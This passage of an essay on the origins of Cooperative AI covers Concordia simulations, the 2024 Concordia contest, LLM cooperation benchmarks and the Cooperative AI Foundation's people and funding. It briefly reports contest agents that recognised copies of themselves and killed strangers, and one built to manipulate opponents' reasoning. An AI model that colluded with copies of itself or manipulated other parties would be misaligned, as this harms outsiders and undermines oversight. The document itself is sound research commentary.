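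The drawback is that the agents' behaviour comes from human text. Vezhnevets and colleagues warned that a language model's training data includes countless papers on the Prisoner's Dilemma, so its choices in the game may repeat that material. It may also reproduce stereotypes of a group instead of its members' actual behaviour, and small changes of wording can alter the result. They considered agreement with new data on real people the best evidence for a simulation, and much stronger than agreement with existing theory, which they said earlier simulations with learning agents had often relied on.

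Language models have since compared poorly with people in a public goods game, in which players decide how much of their money to pay into a shared pot. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), eight of eleven models started close to the human level of giving, but none was close by the final round. People typically give less as the rounds go by, whereas seven models ended up giving more than at the start, three gave the same and one gave less. Contributions from agents following a simple rule of matching what others give fell from 48 to 7 per cent of their money, much as people's do. When players could pay to punish one another, contributions fell furthest in the models that spent most on punishment. Language models can therefore give human-sounding reasons without behaving like human groups, and a much simpler model can match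 human behaviour more closely.

If both kinds of simulation captured the same social forces, their results should at least agree. *Incentives to Build Houses, Trade Houses, or Trade House Building Skills* (Dizaji, 2024) compared them by building similar small economies in Concordia and in the AI-Economist, a reinforcement-learning framework. Six agents gathered materials, built houses, and traded houses and building skills. Under one of three systems of government, each agent chose which materials its own taxes would support. Under the second, the government counted votes, and under the third it decided alone.

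With reinforcement learning, the ratio of building to trading was highest under the voting system. In Concordia, when the game master set taxes to promote equality, agents seemed to build most under the government that decided alone. When it aimed for productivity instead, they seemed to build most under the government that left choices to individuals.

Dizaji called the results "not completely similar", which understates the difference, since the voting system came first only with reinforcement learning. But the study can't establish that the two methods disagree, because it ran each setting only once and reported ratios of building to trading for one method and amounts of each activity for the other. One of the Concordia runs also contained a hallucination, a statement the model made up. It is still unclear whether the methods agree, and agreement would not show that either one resembles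 people.

Researchers also use Concordia for purposes other than modelling people. Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine*, distinguish between users who want a fair test of AI systems, those who want a good story, and those who want a faithful model of the world. Their redesign, which the Cooperative AI Foundation announced as Concordia 2.0 in August 2025, builds the game master from components, just as it does the players. A designer can give the game master strict coded rules for a test or more freedom for a story, and can have agents act in turn, all at once or at their own pace. Swapping a single component, such as the one for planning, can also help show why an agent fails.

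The new flexibility makes it easier to match the set-up to the purpose, but it does not by itself make a simulation more lifelike. This limitation matters more as more people use Concordia. *The Concordia Simulation Builder Is Now Open Source* (2026), from United Nations University, describes a web application that lets people build Concordia simulations without writing code.

### The 2024 Concordia contest

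The Concordia contest ran in late 2024, and *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai et al., 2025) reported the results in December 2025. The contest drew 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted final agents. Every agent ran on the same small language model, Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so that richer teams could not buy an advantage. Entrants wrote only the code around the model, which determined what to remember, what to ask the model and how to combine its answers.

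The contest had five substrates. Friends chose a pub together, merchants haggled over fruit, workers decided whether to strike, and two villages negotiated a defence against raiders. In the fifth, contestants on a reality show talked before playing games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt. The organisers varied the place, time and number of players, and tested the agents on 14 hidden scenarios.

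Agents averaged 0.426 on a scale where 0 is the lowest possible score in each scenario and 1 is the highest. Only five did clearly better than the "rational" agent, a ready-made baseline. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest* (2025) reports that 15 entries beat the best baseline. Both counts fit the published ranking, in which 15 entries rank above the rational agent, but most by margins too small to rule out luck.

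The best agents then played one another. The paper gives the number of finalists as both five and six. Five entries probably reached the final, since one of the six agents in the paper's tables is the rational baseline. The table uses the organisers' Elo ratings, which are calculated from wins and losses, as in chess.

| Agent | Approach | First-round rank (of 26) | Final rank |
|---|---|---|---|
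| taehun_cgcal | Looks for common ground while tracking its own profit | 4 | 1 |
| fluffyagent_v16 | Builds a picture of the other agents, then asks for a trusted adviser's view | 2 | 2 |
| Loss-aversion agent | Rates the possible loss from each action and picks the lowest | 5 | 3 |
| super_agent | Considers the others' states of mind and avoids risk | 3 | 4 |
| Rational baseline | Ready-made agent | 16 | 5 |
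| MegaMind | Switches between "expert" personalities to counter opponents | 1 | 6 |

MegaMind fell from first to last when the partners changed. Under three other ways of counting the results, MegaMind came fourth and the baseline last, while the top three stayed the same. A ranking of cooperative skill therefore depends on the partners, even when every agent uses the same language model.

Before the contest began, Smith and colleagues labelled the skills that each game required. Persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions and discouraging antisocial behaviour each lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points when a scenario called for them. These estimates are hard to interpret because the labels overlap with particular games. Of the five games, only haggling lacks the persuasion label, so the apparent weakness in persuasion may partly reflect something else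 that made haggling easier. Similarly, only the strike and the reality show carry the label for enforcing norms, so the weakness there may partly reflect other features of those two games.

The paper lists other reasons for caution. Several participants said their agents had done much better in the development phase, which suggests they had tuned the agents to the public scenarios. Gemma 2 sometimes produced irrelevant output, so some failures may have had little to do with cooperation. The scenarios were all text, and the 14 of them covered only a small range of social situations. A language model also turned the outcomes into scores, which may have introduced errors.

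### Stronger models since the contest

The average of 0.426 reflects what entrants could achieve with a small model in 2024. Newer tests use stronger models, though mostly in simpler games with a fixed set of moves.

In these games, cooperation is now a bigger problem than competitive skill. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* finds that current models come close to the theoretical ideal in auctions and guessing games. Their cooperation rates differ widely, though the four leading Anthropic models all fall between 69 and 71.5 per cent. *CoopEval* (2026) reports much bleaker results. In its four social dilemmas, every modern model tested mostly defected unless the researchers added a mechanism to support cooperation, and hardly any of the models' answers mentioned trust or social welfare.

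The two findings are easier to reconcile if a model's tendency to cooperate depends heavily on the set-up, as it did for one model in *The Memory Curse* (2026). When models answered without reasoning first, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99 per cent of the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma if its prompt included one past round, and 25 per cent if it included 80. Three other models stayed at about 100 per cent throughout. In Concordia, the designer decides how much of the past to include in the prompt, and that decision could change how cooperative an agent appears.

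High cooperation rates can also be misleading. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) tested models in a game designed to study collective decisions about climate change, in which a group must raise enough money to avert a possible disaster. Most models paid about their fair share whatever the risk of disaster, even when it was zero. If one partner stopped paying in the last round, a group whose other members paid exactly their fair share often missed the target. The contest's definition of cooperative intelligence includes coping with such partners, so habitually paying a fair share does not satisfy it.

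*OpenSocialJax*, the recent test closest to Melting Pot, supports the same conclusion, since its strongest model could describe the dilemma and still fail to solve it. None of these studies repeats the Concordia contest with a current model, so it is unknown how much the 2024 score would rise.

### Prizes that reward spite

The way a contest awards its prizes can also distort what it measures. In *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, a July 2026 post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld points out that most tournaments reward rank. An entrant can then gain by hurting an opponent, even if it loses some points itself, as long as that moves it above the opponent in the ranking. Suppose players in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma sometimes get a chance to secretly subtract 100 points from their opponent's score without losing any themselves.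 An agent trying only to maximize its own points has no reason to do this, but an agent trying to win the tournament always does.

Oesterheld proposes splitting the entrants into two groups. Each agent plays only agents from the other group, but the organisers rank it only against its own group, so nobody gains by harming an opponent. This arrangement gives less information about each agent, because with 40 entrants each one meets 20 opponents instead of 39. Outsiders could also merge the two lists and declare an overall winner, which would restore the incentive to harm opponents. Oesterheld guesses that spite matters little in simple Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments, which offer few ways to hurt an opponent at little loss to oneself, and matters more in complex games or when only a few entrants can win.

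The final of the Concordia contest ranked a small number of entrants in a complex game. Smith and colleagues report no spiteful play, but one team described the contest as a "zero-sum competitive environment" and built an agent to manipulate its opponents' reasoning. Other teams reused the recognition trick of 2023, writing agents that tried to detect copies of themselves. Two of these agents finished 20th and 23rd of 26, so the trick worked less well in conversation than it had in Territory. Splitting the final into two groups would have been difficult because five finalists would have had only two or three opponents each.

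Two groups would not have prevented the killings in Territory either. In 2023 the teams' agents met only the organisers' background agents, and they killed them to gain walls, not to lower a rival's ranking. Counting the background agents' rewards, as Trivedi and colleagues suggested, would address that problem directly. The organisers would then have to decide how much a background agent's loss should weigh against a team's gain, and whether an aggressor's loss should count at all.

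## What the documents show about the link to Cooperative AI

Dafoe, Hughes and their co-authors completed the first draft of their agenda in August 2019. Of the DeepMind work described so far, only the 2017 and 2018 experiments came out before then. Melting Pot, Concordia and the two contests came later, so they could have resulted from the agenda but could not have shaped it. Whether the group supplied the field's methods and people therefore depends on the early experiments and on what the researchers who ran them did next.

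### Who wrote the agenda and who launched the field

Seven of the agenda's eight authors gave DeepMind as an affiliation. The exception was the lead author, Allan Dafoe, then at the University of Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, which lists the agenda as a "DeepMind Report". But DeepMind was much larger than the group that studied social dilemmas. Four of the eight authors (Leibo, Graepel, Hughes and Kevin McKee) had worked on the 2017 paper or the 2018 study of inequity aversion.

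They prepared the agenda for a workshop in December 2020 at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Workshops* lists eight organisers. Graepel, Yoram Bachrach and Kate Larson came from DeepMind. The others were Dafoe, the computer scientists Vincent Conitzer and Sarit Kraus, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, and Dario Amodei, now chief executive of Anthropic. Leibo, Hughes and McKee reviewed submissions. DeepMind was one of three sponsors and employed one of the five keynote speakers.

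In May 2021 a commentary in *Nature* brought the idea to a wider audience. The commentary argued that cooperative intelligence is unlikely to emerge as a by-product of other AI research, according to the University of Waterloo's *Kate Larson and her colleagues publish commentary in Nature* (2021). Neither Leibo nor Hughes was among its six authors. The table compares these documents with the list of trustees and advisers that the Cooperative AI Foundation published in 2026.

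| Person | 2017 or 2018 paper | Agenda, 2020 | Workshop, 2020 | *Nature*, 2021 | Foundation, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thore Graepel | both | author | organiser | author | trustee |
| Joel Leibo | both | author | reviewer | – | adviser |
| Edward Hughes | 2018 | author | reviewer | – | adviser |
| Kevin McKee | 2018 | author | reviewer | – | – |
| Tantum Collins | – | author | reviewer | – | – |
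| Yoram Bachrach | – | author | organiser | author | – |
| Kate Larson | – | author | organiser | author | adviser |
| Allan Dafoe | – | author | organiser | author | trustee |
| Gillian Hadfield | – | – | organiser | author | trustee |
| Eric Horvitz (Microsoft) | – | – | speaker | author | trustee |

Graepel is the only person who appears in every column. Leibo and Hughes, the lead authors of the two experimental papers, helped write the agenda but had a smaller part in launching the field. Author lists don't show how much each person contributed, though. Four of the six people who wrote the *Nature* commentary had just written the longer paper with Leibo and Hughes, so the commentary could easily include the pair's ideas even though they aren't listed as authors.

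The DeepMind group supplied the field with people, but Dafoe, the agenda's lead author, came from outside the company and joined it later. He works there now, as do Leibo and Hughes. Graepel left for Altos Labs, a company that works on rejuvenating cells, and has since returned to lead a team on what might follow artificial general intelligence.

### What the agenda proposes

Dafoe and colleagues distinguished Cooperative AI from AI alignment, the effort to make a machine want what its user intends. They called alignment a "vertical" problem, because the person's wishes take priority over the machine's. Cooperative AI deals mainly with "horizontal" problems between parties whose interests all count, and it takes their basic preferences as given. The agenda sorts the skills needed into four capabilities, and self-driving cars provide an example of each:

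1. **Understanding** means taking account of the consequences of actions, of how others will behave, and of the beliefs and preferences behind their behaviour. A car should recognise that another driver is urgently trying to cross several lanes.
2. **Communication** means sharing information, which is harder when the parties have reasons to mislead each other. A car may need to warn those behind it about debris.
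3. **Commitment** means making promises or threats that others can believe. One car may let another into its lane only if the second commits to moving on.
4. **Institutions** are the norms, rules and authorities that shape everyone's incentives. A city might charge drivers for using congested roads.

The Prisoner's Dilemma shows why commitment needs separate treatment. In the agenda's version, each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1.5 and the cooperator loses 0.5. Both players already know these payoffs, so neither better understanding nor more talk will help. But when one player can bind itself to cooperate if, and only if, the other does, the other has to choose between 1 and 0, and cooperates.

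Dafoe and colleagues also warned that these capabilities can do harm. Criminals and price-fixing firms cooperate in ways that hurt outsiders. Agents in the 2023 Melting Pot contest did this on a small scale when they recognised one another and killed strangers. An agent that understands others well can also manipulate or threaten them. The agenda's working hypothesis is that large, widely shared gains in cooperative skill usually do more good than harm. One argument is that gains in cooperation add up, while gains in coercion tend to cancel out when everyone makes them, as when two chess players both train.

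### What the agenda takes from the experiments

The citations suggest that Dafoe and colleagues drew little on the 2017 and 2018 papers. They cite the 2017 paper once, as an example of research on cooperation among artificial agents, and the 2018 paper once, in a list of work on how social norms emerge. They don't report either paper's findings, such as those on the effects of scarcity, network size or guilt.

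The agenda cites other papers by members of the group more often. A 2020 study by Raphael Köster, Hadfield, Leibo and a fourth author appears three times. It examines how agents learn to enforce and obey rules. The agenda also cites work that Leibo and Hughes co-wrote on communication in sequential social dilemmas, and an essay by Leibo, Hughes, Graepel and Marc Lanctot on how competition helps agents learn.

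Even the case for studying mixed-motive games, in which interests partly coincide and partly conflict, rests on other evidence. Dafoe and colleagues point to a catalogue of the 144 distinct games that two players with two choices each can play, if only the order of their preferences matters. In the great majority, the players have some interest in common. Dafoe and colleagues also used keywords to sort research papers by the type of game studied, then counted citations. About 10 to 15 per cent of the multi-agent work that machine learning and reinforcement learning papers cited concerned pure conflict, compared with 2 per cent for economics papers and 4 per cent for other multi-agent papers. They acknowledge that keywords are a rough guide, but the count supports their view that AI researchers had paid too much attention to games like chess and Go.

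The agenda's approach to research is much closer to the experiments. Its authors described themselves as "especially impressed by and immersed in" deep learning and reinforcement learning. From that perspective, they called for training environments in which cooperative capabilities are crucial to success and also "non-trivial, learnable, and measurable". Cleanup fits this description well, because selfish agents fail at it, guilty agents can learn to solve it, and the group's return measures how well they do. The authors also wanted the field to move from zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, to social dilemmas. Since half the authors had worked on such experiments, it is reasonable to think that this part of the agenda came largely from the group's own practice.

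An earlier statement of the workshop's aims, from September 2020, describes a need for environments in which cooperative skills are crucial, learnable and non-trivial, but does not include the word "measurable". Melting Pot, released in 2021, was an attempt to measure these skills. In this case, the agenda and the experiments probably developed together.

The paper's citations are hard to interpret for two reasons. Dafoe and colleagues admit that their review of earlier work has a "heavy bias towards multi-agent research", the background of most of them. If the social dilemma experiments had been the main source, a review with this bias should have given them more space. But the reference list also omits the 2017 commons study by Perolat, Leibo and others that led to Harvest. Leibo almost certainly knew of that study, so a missing citation is weak evidence that a work had no influence.

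Large parts of the agenda draw little on the experiments. Agents in Gathering and Cleanup couldn't sign contracts or bind themselves to promises. The discussion of commitment draws instead on political scientists such as James Fearon and Robert Powell, who traced costly conflicts between rational parties to poor information or to promises that nobody can enforce. One example in that discussion is a compact among American states, in which each state promises its electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote once enough other states have made the same promise.

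The discussion of formal institutions draws on economics and on the theory of voting, auctions and fair division. It includes Arrow's theorem, which shows that no voting rule can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions without making one voter a dictator. The experiments overlap most with the discussion of informal norms, because agents in Harvest punished those who took too much.

### Other lines of descent

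Long before DeepMind existed, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited researchers to submit programs to tournaments of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The winner, tit-for-tat, cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move. Axelrod explained that it succeeded because it starts out cooperative, punishes defection, forgives it afterwards, and is easy to predict. Dafoe and colleagues use this explanation to show why agents need to understand one another's strategies. The 2023 and 2024 contests also took submitted agents, so they look more like Axelrod's tournaments than like the 2017 experiments.

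Kraus's work has a particularly strong claim to be among the origins of Cooperative AI. In 1997, twenty years before Gathering, she argued that researchers should draw on other disciplines to study cooperation between agents with mixed motives as well as between those with a shared goal. She classified such research by how far the agents' interests coincide, how many agents there are and of what kind, what institutions they could build, and how many resources communication and computation require. Dafoe and colleagues credit this scheme and say that its dimensions recur in their own paper. They don't acknowledge any influence from the 2017 experiments as explicitly. Kraus also helped organise the 2020 workshop and gave a keynote there.

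Other researchers were training agents on social dilemmas at about the same time as DeepMind. In 2017, Jakob Foerster and colleagues published a method in which an agent considers how its behaviour will change what its opponent learns. DeepMind's 2017 agents did not do this. The agenda cites Foerster's method, though in a passage on teaching. That same year, Adam Lerer and Alexander Peysakhovich, at Facebook, used deep reinforcement learning to build agents that cooperate in social dilemmas but respond to exploitation. The agenda doesn't cite their paper. Because several teams were working on the problem, something like the agenda's experimental programme might well have appeared without Gathering.

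AI safety researchers had their own reasons for taking up cooperation. Dafoe and colleagues mention a 2020 agenda by Andrew Critch and David Krueger that partly concerns it. They don't cite the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with conflict involving advanced AI, although its researcher Jesse Clifton wrote an agenda on cooperation and conflict while they were drafting their 2020 paper. The Cooperative AI Foundation's early seminar programme lists Clifton with both the centre and the foundation. He is now a trustee of the foundation and a grantmaker at its main funder. These roles clearly link the centre to the field's institutions, but its influence on the 2020 paper is unclear.

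### Money and institutions

The Cooperative AI Foundation's first money came from the Center for Emerging Risk Research, not DeepMind. The center, a Swiss nonprofit concerned with the quality of life of future generations, had committed $15 million when the foundation announced its plans alongside the *Nature* commentary in May 2021. The center has since become Macroscopic Ventures, according to the EA Forum's *Cooperative AI Foundation*. The foundation's five prospective trustees were Dafoe, Hadfield, Horvitz, Amodei and Ruairi Donnelly, none of whom had worked on the 2017 or 2018 papers.

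Open Charities' *COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION* records that the foundation became a registered charity in December 2022. The Charity Commission's *Financial history COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION* reports total income of about £6.8 million for 2022 to 2024, nearly all from donations, and spending of about £4.2 million. These totals don't identify the donors or show how much of the original commitment had arrived. A full list of donors would show who wanted the work to happen, but not where the field's ideas came from, because a funder can choose an existing idea without having had any part in it.

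Joint projects are better evidence of a working relationship. The foundation and DeepMind researchers collaborated on the Melting Pot and Concordia contests. Both contests used software by Leibo and his collaborators, which gave them direct influence on how the new field tests agents, regardless of their part in writing its agenda. By 2026, two of the foundation's six trustees, Dafoe and Graepel, and several of its advisers, including Leibo and Hughes, worked at Google DeepMind.

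Graepel joined the foundation's board in October 2025. Norman and Hammond (2025), in *Thore Graepel Joins Board of Trustees*, credited him as an author of two papers that "launched cooperative AI as a field". They presumably meant the 2020 agenda and the *Nature* commentary. If so, the foundation's account of its origins starts with the proposals for a field rather than with the experiments.

DeepMind became a funding partner in June 2026. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026) offers researchers up to $10 million in total, in grants of up to $300,000 or $1 million, to study the risks that arise when many organisations' AI agents interact. ARIA is a British government research agency. Google's charitable arm also supports the call. Neither the foundation nor DeepMind published how much each partner is paying.

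The first of the call's four priorities, building realistic, reproducible environments for testing groups of agents, continues the approach of Melting Pot. The other three are the science of agent networks; the systems that agents use for identity, reputation and commitment; and the oversight of agents already in use. The work on reputation and commitment follows the parts of the 2020 agenda that drew least on the DeepMind experiments.

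The partners traced the call to more recent work. Schmidt Sciences said that three recent papers had inspired it, among them DeepMind's *Distributional AGI Safety*, on the risks of powerful AI emerging from networks of weaker systems. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* cites the *Nature* commentary for the benefits of cooperation between agents. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) called the collective behaviour of agents "a new area of research" and pointed to a framework the company had published in 2025. It did not mention the company's social dilemma experiments, although these had shown groups of agents exhausting a shared resource eight years earlier. An announcement need not give a full history, but this one was an obvious place to mention the experiments if the company saw them as the start of this work.

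In September 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation appointed its first chief executive, Brigit Goebelbecker, a strategist at the UK AI Security Institute (Fernández Ashman, 2026, *CAIF Appoints First CEO*). In its advertisement for the post, *Chief Executive Officer* (2026), the foundation said that advanced AI had arrived faster than it expected, and that even its understanding of what cooperative AI means "may need to evolve".
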